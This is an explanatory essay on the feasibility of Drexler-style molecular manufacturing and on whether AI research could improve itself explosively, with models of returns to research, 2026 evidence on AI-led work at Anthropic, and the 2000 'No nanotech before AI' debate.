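Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 article he argued that an assembler would have to control every atom near the site of a reaction, and that the fingers needed to do this would not fit because they are also made of atoms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would bond to the finger carrying it, so the assembler often could not release the atom.

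*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two debated whether such assemblers could work. Drexler answered that none of his designs had the fingers Smalley described for holding individual atoms. An assembler would bring one reactive molecule to another, and the other atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes also work without such fingers.

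Smalley then agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes need water, and that biology cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. He argued that Drexler's machines would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries if they were to work without water.

Drexler replied that controlling the position of molecules could replace the enzyme. In a solution, molecules collide at random, so chemists rely on some sites being more reactive than others. A machine could hold two molecules together at the right place and angle, and their vibrations would make them collide there more than a trillion times a second. The machine could also prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart.

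In his last letter, Smalley objected that a robot arm moves molecules in only a few directions, while a reaction depends on the movements of many atoms at once. He thought the molecules would react, but usually in the wrong way, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

This is a weaker claim than impossibility, and a short list of reactions might be enough, because a self-copying factory needs only those that make its own parts. In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published calculations for a set of nine tools, made only of hydrogen, carbon and germanium, that could build diamond structures and more of the same tools. However, Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, says that nobody has published an experiment that directly follows up on this work.

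Sticky fingers are a problem for at least some reactions. Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues had earlier simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The pair bonded to the surface easily, but when the tool pulled away, pulling the pair off took less energy than leaving it behind. A tool with germanium at its tip failed four times out of five, and one with silicon failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, and simulations that disagree this much cannot replace an experiment.

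The physicist Richard Jones accepts cells as evidence for a sophisticated nanotechnology, but he thinks they support a different kind from Drexler's. His Soft Machines essay *The slow road to digital matter* (about 2025) describes the conditions inside a cell. Molecules constantly jostle one another, surfaces attract strongly, and water is so viscous at this scale that inertia has almost no effect. A bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom. Cells' designs suit these conditions. In self-assembly, for example, the jostling brings the parts together, and many proteins work by changing shape. Jones thinks Drexler was wrong to borrow his designs from mechanical engineering, which developed at a scale where inertia matters and jostling does not.

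Drexler's factories would avoid many of these conditions, because their working parts would be stiff and dry. He also argued in 1981 that evolution can reach only what small steps can produce, so the absence of wheels in animals does not prove that wheels are useless. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks cells show that nanofactories are impossible, but it also weakens cells as evidence that nanofactories are possible, because the more a nanofactory differs from a cell, the less we can infer from the cell about whether the factory would work.

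Official reviews have not resolved the question. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive of the idea, but its report discussed it on only two pages and cited very little of the technical work. The neuroscientist and nanotechnologist Adam Marblestone told Open Philanthropy (2014) that molecular manufacturing seems compatible in principle with known physics.

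In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who moves atoms with microscopes, says that atomically precise manufacturing is probably feasible in principle for a fairly narrow range of materials, and that silicon looks more promising than diamond. If he is right, the broad claim in *Engines of Creation* is wrong, but a factory that could copy itself might still be possible.

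### From present tools to a factory

Researchers can start by designing molecules that assemble themselves in water or by using microscopes to move atoms one at a time. Drexler prefers to start in water. In *Nanosystems*, he works backwards from the finished factory to a series of simpler systems. The earliest would join building blocks in solution. Later machines would still work in liquid but control where reactions happen, and machines with a sealed, inert interior would then build diamond-like materials.

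He described one possible intermediate machine to Open Philanthropy, a 3D printer made of biological molecules with a light-controlled head that would move in steps of about a nanometre. The head would remove protective groups from chosen sites on a surface, and molecules drifting through the solution would then bind there. The printer would not be stiff enough to position individual small molecules.

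Protein design has made the most progress. In 1981 Drexler conceded that chemists could not predict a natural protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. He argued that engineers would not need to, because they could choose sequences that folded predictably. By 2006 he could report that designing and making a new protein took weeks. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts protein structures.

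DNA nanotechnology, which Ned Seeman founded, comes closest to building from a digital plan. In 2006, Drexler wrote that researchers could design and make a three-dimensional DNA structure of a million atoms in one working day. One group has since used DNA robots against tumours in mice. But DNA is soft, and the range of materials is small.

Chemists have also made molecular motors, for which Ben Feringa shared a Nobel Prize in 2016. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and releases it as the acidity of the solution changes. Rintamaki thinks motors like these fall far short of the performance of those in *Nanosystems*. Jones writes on Soft Machines that both DNA devices and molecular motors are laboratory demonstrations that have not reached mass use. The soft nanotechnology that has reached most people is the packaging that carries messenger RNA in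 covid vaccines.

None of these soft machines has built a hard, dry one. Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how engineers could make that transition, although he could not rule it out. ARIA's programme, still at an early stage in 2026, will test part of the transition. If the programme succeeds, proteins will make inorganic materials of the kind that Smalley said biology could not make.

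The other starting point is the scanning probe microscope, which moves a sharp tip over a surface and can push, pull or pick up single atoms. Mechanosynthesis means using mechanical force in this way to make or break chosen bonds. Rintamaki lists five milestones on the way to a factory: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. Researchers have reached only the first. The table combines results that he and GiveWell describe.

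| Year | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms at 4 kelvin | The atoms slid over the surface without forming strong bonds |
| 1999–2000 | Two groups used microscope tips to join atoms and molecules into new molecules | They made only small, single molecules |
| 2003 | A Japanese group removed silicon atoms from a silicon surface and put atoms back, using mechanical force at 78 kelvin | The atoms went back into an existing surface |
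| By 2014 | Researchers swapped tin atoms on a tip for silicon atoms in a surface | The result was a flat pattern |
| 2016 | Researchers made a rewritable kilobyte memory out of atoms | The memory was also flat |
| 2021 and 2023 | Two groups calculated how a tip could lift and place atoms repeatedly | The work was theoretical, and Rintamaki doubts that either method would scale |

Diamond has been much harder to work with than silicon. Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s, produced mainly theory and had one experimental team, led by Moriarty. His group began work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few poorly resolved images of the surface.

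The tip was part of the difficulty. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged tip by applying a voltage pulse or pressing it into the surface, which leaves silicon atoms at its end. Diamond is too hard for this, so they had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200°C and cooling. The group changed to silicon and operated an atomic switch by mechanical force.

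The diamond work therefore provides almost no evidence on whether Freitas and Merkle's calculated reactions would work, because nobody got far enough to try them. It does show that theorists had overlooked a basic practical problem. In 2023 Moriarty said that researchers had still not used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

### Keeping errors rare

Heat makes every part of a machine vibrate, and a vibrating arm may put a molecule in the wrong place. Drexler designs short, thick arms because they are stiffer and so move less. *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (Drexler, 2013) relies on computer models of stiff structures for the same reason.

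The chance that thermal motion carries an arm's tip too far from its target falls exponentially as the arm gets stiffer. If the arm resists sideways movement with stiffness k, its typical displacement in each direction at temperature T is √(k_B T/k), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The chance that the tip is more than a distance d from the target is exp(−k d²/2k_B T). The table uses room temperature and a distance of 0.1 nanometres, somewhat less than the length of a bond in diamond.

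| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nanometres) | Chance of missing by more than 0.1 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.020 | 6 in a million |
| 20 | 0.014 | 3 in 100 billion |
| 30 | 0.012 | 2 in 10^16 |

Tripling the arm's stiffness from 10 to 30 reduces these errors by a factor of about 30 billion. This explains why Drexler wants materials like diamond, and why soft protein machines could only be an intermediate step.

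*Nanosystems* also describes a minimal assembler with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. Freitas and Merkle report that it could tolerate one error in 10^8 operations, while Drexler expected one in 10^15 from mature systems. If each operation adds one atom, one error in 10^8 operations would mean an average of 0.2 errors per copy, and about 82 per cent of copies would be perfect. At one error in a million, each copy would have about 20 errors, and almost no copies would be perfect.

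The formula covers only arms that miss their target. Smalley objected that molecules in the right place would react in the wrong way, which a stiffer arm does not prevent. Drexler's 1981 answer was to inspect the work. If a machine makes one error in 10,000 operations and inspection misses one error in 10,000, only one error per 10^8 operations remains. Some cells copy DNA with about one error in 10^11, partly because they correct copying mistakes. A factory could also discard faulty parts before using them. At one error in 10,000 operations, about 90 per cent of parts with a thousand atoms would be perfect.

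Both methods require the machine to find its errors, and Moriarty lists seeing what is being built and correcting mistakes among the main unsolved problems. Actual error rates are far higher than Drexler's designs allow. In 2004 Moriarty wrote that he had lost count of the experiments that ended because a molecule stuck to the tip instead of moving across the surface. The calculations show that errors could be rare enough if the chemistry is reliable, but finding out whether it is will require long series of operations.

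### Building at a useful scale

One arm would be too slow to make a useful product. A gram of carbon contains 5 × 10^22 atoms, so an arm placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to place them all. Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) therefore describes how to combine huge numbers of small fabricators into one factory, in enough detail to estimate its mass, volume and power requirements. Convergent assembly then joins the fabricators' output into large products.

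But someone would have to make the first fabricators without a factory. A microscope that placed one atom a second without mistakes would take 231 days to build a minimal assembler of 20 million atoms. At one atom a minute, it would take 38 years.

Growth would be much faster once an assembler could copy itself. A minimal assembler would weigh about 4 × 10^−16 grams, so 61 doublings would produce a kilogram of them. Even at one doubling a day, that would take two months. Most of the work comes before the first copy, so decades of slow progress would not show that later growth would be slow.

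Self-assembly avoids the need to build the first machine atom by atom, because trillions of molecules can come together at once. But Moriarty told GiveWell that the parts have to bind weakly at first, so that they can slide into place, and strongly afterwards if the product is to be strong. In 2014 he thought researchers had very little idea how to get from structures of 20 nanometres to structures of a millimetre, a range that includes most of the meso-scale.

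Rintamaki is more optimistic than Moriarty about the whole proposal. He thinks the mathematics of *Nanosystems* works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines turn out slower or weaker than Drexler calculated. But he says he will remain sceptical about large atomically precise objects until he sees one.

### Why progress has been slow

Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025. In his essay on Soft Machines, Jones judges that Drexler's version remains largely unrealised and considers political, practical and conceptual explanations. These explanations lead to different predictions about whether more intelligence, such as advanced AI, would help.

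Drexler favours the political explanation. In his account, stories about swarms of tiny robots eating the world alarmed the public, and researchers who worked on particles and coatings responded by dismissing molecular manufacturing as nonsense. According to Drexler, the organisers of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative invited no speakers on the subject and gave it no funding. If politics was the main obstacle, AI could help a great deal, because it could do the work that scientists had avoided.

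Jones is not convinced. He argues that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a scientist's career, and that American disputes did not constrain researchers elsewhere. If molecular manufacturing were easy, he asks, why has nobody done it in China? Britain's experience partly supports him, because a public research council funded Moriarty's work and the diamond experiments still stalled. But one team working on diamond for ten months is a weak test, and a larger programme might have got further.

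The practical explanation is that Drexler and his followers underestimated how hard the work would be. Jones identified six practical challenges in 2005 and thinks researchers have made little progress on them since. This explanation fits the experimental record best. The diamond team never got to test the chemistry because it could not image the surface clearly.

If the problems are practical, how much AI can help depends on what is slowing the work. AI can search through designs, speed up some simulations, recognise good images and learn to repair microscope tips. But researchers still have to prepare samples, and each experiment takes time. AI would help most if it could reduce the number of experiments needed, or run many at once in automated laboratories. Drexler now argues that AI has unblocked the field.

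Jones's conceptual explanation is that Drexler took the wrong lesson from biology. If so, he says, it is not clear that AI would help. This may be too pessimistic. An AI that understood the problem could abandon Drexler's designs and work on machines more like cells, and AI is already very useful for designing proteins. But those machines would be a different technology from the one Drexler proposed.

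A technology based on cells could still grow quickly, since some bacteria double in less than an hour, about as fast as Drexler's factory. But like duckweed, it would have trouble making metals and chips. If Jones is right, machines on the bottom-up route would still depend on the industries that Drexler's factory was supposed to replace.

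## How machine intelligence could improve itself

On the top-down route, AI does the research that produces better AI. The feedback can start without new factories, because a better algorithm runs on existing chips and copying a program takes almost no time. Like the Autofac, the process imports its "vitamins", in this case chips and electricity, but software can improve a great deal while their supply stays the same. How fast it improves depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

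### Good's argument in premises

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has three premises:

- Machines can become better designers than people.
- Designing machines is one of the things such machines can do.
- Each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder.

The feedback that drives an intelligence explosion could start with a machine less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine, one that surpassed people only at AI research and was mediocre at law or medicine. Experiments increasingly suggest that such a machine is possible.

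Most of the dispute is about whether each improvement is much harder than the last. Suppose an AI makes itself 10 per cent better and therefore does research 10 per cent faster. The next 10 per cent improvement will arrive sooner than the last if it takes 5 per cent more work, but later if it takes 20 per cent more. The AI improves itself in both cases, but an explosion follows only if the work required grows more slowly than the AI's ability to do it.

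### A model of the feedback

A simple model makes this precise. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. If engineers halve the computation a model needs for a given job, A doubles. Let R be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done on the software so far. The model assumes that, in suitable units,

A = R^r

where r is the returns parameter, the number of times A doubles for each doubling of R. If r is 2, doubling all past research doubles efficiency twice. If r is 0.5, researchers have to double R twice to double efficiency once.

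Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Whenever A doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But for A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time each doubling takes, compared with the previous one:

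2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so the whole infinite series of doublings takes 1/(1 − 0.7937), or about 4.8, times as long as the first. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and progress slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

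| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Years for ten doublings | Years for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 17,900 | no limit |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

No real software could complete the infinite series in the last column, because every job takes some minimum amount of computation. As software approached that minimum, r would have to fall, and the explosion would end.

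The table also assumes that nobody adds chips. If computing power keeps growing, progress need not slow even when r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and computing power doubles every year. The extra chips double the number of AI researchers, which brings 0.7 doublings of efficiency. That gain allows still more AI researchers, who bring another 0.49 doublings, then 0.34, and so on. The sum is 0.7/(1 − 0.7), so efficiency settles at a constant rate of about 2.3 doublings a year, compared with 0.7 without this feedback. When r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

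Handing research over to AI could therefore cause a large acceleration without causing an explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, estimates that on the trends of early 2025, the amount of research AI could do would grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. The 25-fold figure combines a 2.5-fold annual increase in the computing capacity available for running AI systems with a roughly tenfold annual increase in the AI work each unit of computation can do. Once AI did as much research as people, total research effort would suddenly grow many times faster than it ever had, whatever the value of r.

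### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a type of software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. One measure of improvement is the computation needed to train a model to a given standard, which was falling about threefold a year according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Effort is harder to measure because AI research uses both people and computing power, which have grown at different rates.

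Whether the estimate of r allows a software explosion can depend on how research effort is measured. If cumulative effort doubled every year while efficiency tripled, r would be log 3/log 2, or about 1.6, and software progress could become explosive. If effort also tripled, r would be exactly 1. If effort grew as fast as the computation in the largest training runs, about 4.5-fold a year, r would be 0.73.

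In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied more careful statistics to several kinds of software. Their estimates were about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, on opposite sides of the threshold. Stockfish has unusually good records because its developers log the tests they run on each proposed change. Image recognition is more like the AI that would be doing the research, but nobody kept such a log for the whole field, so the amount of research effort that went into it is much less certain.

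Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) draws on this evidence and uses a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. The true r may be higher than the historical figures suggest, because better algorithms make AI more capable as well as reducing the computation it needs, and the figures count only the computation saved. But r may be lower if the number of chips stays fixed, because some past progress came from researchers having more computing power every year.

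A middle value of 1.2 for r weakly favours an explosion. A thousandfold improvement would take longer than recorded history at the bottom of the range and two and a half years at the top. Nobody knows whether r would stay the same over so many doublings, since the data come from people improving much less capable software.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which requires chips. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments, and most might be idle while they waited for their turn.

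The model can include diminishing returns from adding researchers by making the speed of research proportional to the number of researchers to the power a, where a is less than 1. If a is 0.5, twice as many researchers do only 1.41 times as much research in the same time. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. An explosion therefore requires r × a to be greater than 1. With r at 1.5 and a at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.12 times as long as the last, so progress slows, whereas it would explode without diminishing returns. If a is 0.5, an explosion requires an r above 2.

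The limit could be stricter than that. Suppose a project spends a third of its time waiting for experiments that nothing can shorten. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only three times as fast.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for evidence of such a limit in figures on staff and computing power at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits the speed of research however many researchers there are, while above 1 there is no such limit. Their estimate was about 2.6 when they treated all computing power alike, but roughly zero when they allowed for the growing size of the largest training runs. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

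The two results depend on how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better algorithms ease the shortage, because each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments. If an idea has to work at full scale before anyone can trust it, the experiments grow as fast as the best models do. AI could also waste less computing power by choosing experiments better, catching bugs before a run starts and stopping hopeless runs early. Human experts already try to do all of this, but they are expensive and can't watch every run.

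METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the findings quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no significant sign that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the idea that a hard ceiling is close. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in its final view. Anthropic also kept adding chips, so its experience does not show what would happen if the supply were fixed.

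### How far the loop had closed by late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

"Led" refers to level AL4 on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, with AI collaborating on roughly two-thirds (AL3) and leading about a quarter (AL4). None of the areas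 Anthropic measured had reached AL5, where AI would also find the problem, decide what to do about it and put the solution into use.

About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform. Hall had imagined the same number of AIs, but his needed no supervision.

The 26 per cent is the share of work that AI led, not a gain in speed. If the AI-led work took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would take 74 per cent as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helped with most of the remaining work. It could be smaller if the agents did many jobs that people would otherwise have skipped, since those jobs raise AI's share of the work without saving people time.

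The method adds more uncertainty. Anthropic worked from Slack messages and other internal documents, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. Official statistics cannot easily replace these documents. Epoch AI points out that the standard American database of jobs describes tasks far too broadly to track the automation of AI research. The index also leaves out computing power and the difficulty of finding further improvements, so researchers cannot use it to estimate r.

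A person who supervises AI-led work still decides which questions to ask. Anthropic tested a small part of this skill by showing Claude difficult moments from real research sessions and comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Picking the next step is easier than deciding which project deserves a year of work, but a project consists largely of such steps.

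Anthropic has reported that its contributors add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what each researcher could do. The eightfold increase in code does not directly measure the speed-up. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will shift time from coding to that other work. In that case, METR calculated, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code.

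Staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People may mean different things by such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict definition for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain: AI would have to be as useful as having every employee work four hours in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood thought a fourfold gain very unlikely by that definition.

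METR's assessors had access to Anthropic's staff and internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic's index of test scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A faster increase in training computation did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate that AI use accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration.

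This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

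If the staff estimated their own productivity correctly, a 12-fold gain for individuals produced only a twofold gain for the company. Time spent waiting for experiments or for people could explain the gap. The Decoder reports that human review of code had become a new bottleneck at Anthropic. The staff may also have overestimated their gains, and METR treated their answers as very weak evidence.

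New methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures of AI ability, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers introduced reasoning models at about the same time as they expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, so the effects are hard to separate. METR also thought that causes other than AI played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

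Even if AI caused the whole doubling of pace, r could be above or below 1. With r at 0.7 and a growing supply of chips, full automation would more than triple the pace of progress, which would then stop accelerating. Doubling times would have to keep shrinking without faster growth in computing power to show that r is above 1. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found experts divided over whether progress would accelerate or level off. It warned that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because the experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

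### Would AI improve only what it can measure?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it is a mistake to treat AI ability as a single quantity, as the discussion so far has done. He thinks automated research could raise test scores very quickly without producing an AI that is superhuman at most things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

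Reed starts by observing that AI gets good at what it has practised. Models could pass a bar examination long before they could do a lawyer's job, and they still lost at noughts and crosses. Developers often add skills one at a time. At Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI, an engineer might spend a week building an environment to fix a single failure.

In most fields, AI companies have few examples of actual work to train their models on. Programming is an exception, because programmers put their code on the internet. People in other jobs mostly post descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. In his example, Claude could write convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but played it badly.

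An AI that did research in a sealed data centre would therefore have to judge its successors by tests, which can mislead. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of programming.

An experiment at Anthropic gave a similar result. Nine copies of Claude worked on a problem in AI safety research, and their score was the share of a performance gap that their method closed. They closed 97 per cent of it on small models. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in a week. But gentic.news' *Anthropic's Autonomous AI Researchers Ace Lab Test, Fail Production Transfer* reports that the winning method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. This is the failure Reed predicts, in a field where AI ought to be strong. However, it is only one experiment,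 and methods that people develop on small models often fail on large ones too.

Reed considers three ways in which AI might escape the problem:

- **Learning from less data.** AI might become as good as people at learning from a few examples. Reed answers that this is no help when there are no examples at all. He also doubts that algorithms have improved much in this respect, because better data seem to explain much of the past progress.
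- **Simulation.** AI might generate its own practice. Reed answers that a simulator has to know what success looks like, and in a market that depends on what millions of people turn out to want. Until they choose, the information doesn't exist anywhere.
- **Learning on the job.** AI might invent a general method of learning and pick up everything else once it left the data centre. Reed answers that nobody can tell which learning method is best without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

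Reed's answer about learning on the job is his least convincing. Researchers could withhold all the data from one field from an AI, then measure how quickly it learned that field. They could repeat this with hundreds of games, programming languages and sciences, and an AI that learned all of them quickly would probably learn some unfamiliar jobs quickly too. It would still need practice, but perhaps for days instead of years. The data would still have to come from the world, as Reed says, but gathering it would not slow the AI's progress very much.

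A second reply is that AI research is unusually easy to measure. A program can count how much computation a model uses and how well it predicts text, so the feedback in the model of A and R could operate even if Reed is right about law and business. His objection would then limit what the explosion produced. It could produce an enormous supply of automated AI researchers and programmers, while other abilities developed only as fast as the AI could practise them. This might not be a singularity on Vinge's definition, since the AI would not surpass people in general ability.

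Reed's case also depends on AI being isolated from the wider economy. He accepts that AI could become superhuman in most fields if companies used it throughout the economy. AI companies do sell access to their models while they do their research. But customers may not share the most useful data, and for many kinds of work it takes months to find out whether the work succeeded.

METR's findings concern well-specified tasks, and METR says that its focus on tasks that are easy to check is one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. But it also found signs that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, the opposite of what one would expect from Goodhart's law.

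The objection is most serious for skills whose tests are slow and happen outside the computer. An AI can find out in minutes whether a new algorithm is faster, but someone has to build and fly a new drone to find out whether it would help an army.

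## Whether either route needs the other

A factory that copies itself still needs someone to design each new product, and an AI that designs a drone still needs someone to build it. Either route could proceed alone if people can do the missing work quickly enough, but otherwise it has to wait for the other.

### "No nanotech before AI"

Some people who accepted the idea of Drexler's assemblers doubted that the machines would change much without AI. They argued about this for four days in July 2000 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life. Dan Fabulich started the discussion with *No nanotech before AI* (2000), and the replies have the same title.

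Fabulich had been thinking about a website by Lyle Burkhead. Burkhead (1999), in *Re: Geniebusters*, argued that moving atoms was never the exciting part of Drexler's vision. The exciting part was the assumption that a machine at least as intelligent as a person would design and organise everything for nothing. Without such "Genies", he wrote, molecular manufacturing "is just agribusiness". Burkhead thought Genies were impossible, because anything able to make human decisions would want to be paid. Fabulich rejected that conclusion, since paying one AI is very different from paying a whole economy of people, but he kept the point about design. His argument has four premises:

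- People already have manipulators that can build a house or a robot, and computers control some of them.
- Nobody has automated the building of a house, so manipulators are not what is missing.
- An assembler is one more manipulator, and automating large structures with it would be no easier.
- Without AI, engineers would solve the problem at the pace of robotics, "unstoppably, but gradually".

An assembler without AI would therefore change the world slowly. Fabulich concluded that nobody could use nanotechnology to win a race against AI, because they would need AI to finish it.

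The manipulators mostly exist. A crew with cranes, drills and nail guns can build any house. But a robot arm from 2000 may not have been able to thread a cable through a wall, even with a person guiding it, so part of what was missing may have been dexterous manipulators.

**Is intelligence what is missing?** Fabulich considered another explanation: automatic building might not be profitable. A universal assembler would offer a much bigger reward and attract more investment, although he wondered how investors would earn a return on a box that could make more boxes. He still expected the problem to be extremely hard, and developments since mostly support him. Construction firms now 3D-print the walls of some houses, but people still do the wiring, plumbing and roofing.

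The premise that an assembler is just another manipulator drew the most replies. John Clark (2000) thought building with atoms takes much less intelligence than working on an assembly line. In his view, a car factory handles thousands of kinds of parts, which are fragile in different ways and never quite identical. Nearly everything we know is made of about 20 elements, and all hydrogen atoms are exactly alike. Atoms are also cheap and don't get scratched. A rod can be 27 or 28 atoms long but never 27.56, so small errors in length cannot build up. Atoms also combine in only a few ways, somewhat like Lego bricks.

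Fabulich answered that Drexler had not designed his machines one atom at a time. *Nanosystems* is full of struts, bearings and levers, because designers find it easier to think in larger pieces, and those pieces can break and interact in complicated ways. Fabulich also asked why robots don't put up at least the skeletons of buildings. He noted that steel beams are cheap, and questioned whether the job would become much easier if their lengths varied by no more than 1 per cent.

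Clark thought the variation mattered a lot. Workers on a car assembly line spend much of their time bending and pushing parts until they line up, and they have to do it differently for each car. If every car needed the same movements, a factory could have recorded them in the 1950s and replayed them ever since. An embryo, by contrast, develops without any intelligence from a compact set of instructions in its DNA.

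Hanson pointed out that a manufacturer can use less intelligence in assembly by putting more into the design or by controlling the conditions better. Chip factories, for example, control their materials very tightly and move wafers with almost no human handling. An embryo also needs little intelligence to assemble, but evolution took billions of years to find its instructions. Shifting intelligence out of assembly isn't always cheaper, and nobody knows how far it can go.

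It also works better inside a factory than outside. Hal Finney argued that perfect parts and atomically precise steps would let machines assemble things by rote, checking each step and discarding faulty pieces. The finished object would still have to fit its site, he added, but builders might solve this by laying a smooth foundation first. Chris Hibbert was less hopeful, arguing that assemblers scattered beside a river would have no information about where the road should connect, how deep to sink the supports or how wide a channel to leave for ships.

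Clark therefore seems right about replication, since a factory in a sealed box could copy itself by rote, but Fabulich seems right about most of the things people would want the copies to make. Clark conceded part of this in a passage that Hanson quotes, saying that designing a complex machine without AI would be as difficult as it is now.

**Would people design too slowly?** Hanson had argued in an earlier discussion that using nanotechnology to develop better nanotechnology would not necessarily bring fast change, because people have to imagine, test, tune and sell each design. One company's founder had predicted that diamond-building assemblers would arrive in 2010. Robert Bradbury (2000) pointed out that the engineers who would use them by that date were just entering high school, and few were planning such a career. Eight years after *Nanosystems*, nobody had published an atom-by-atom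 design for a nanocomputer.

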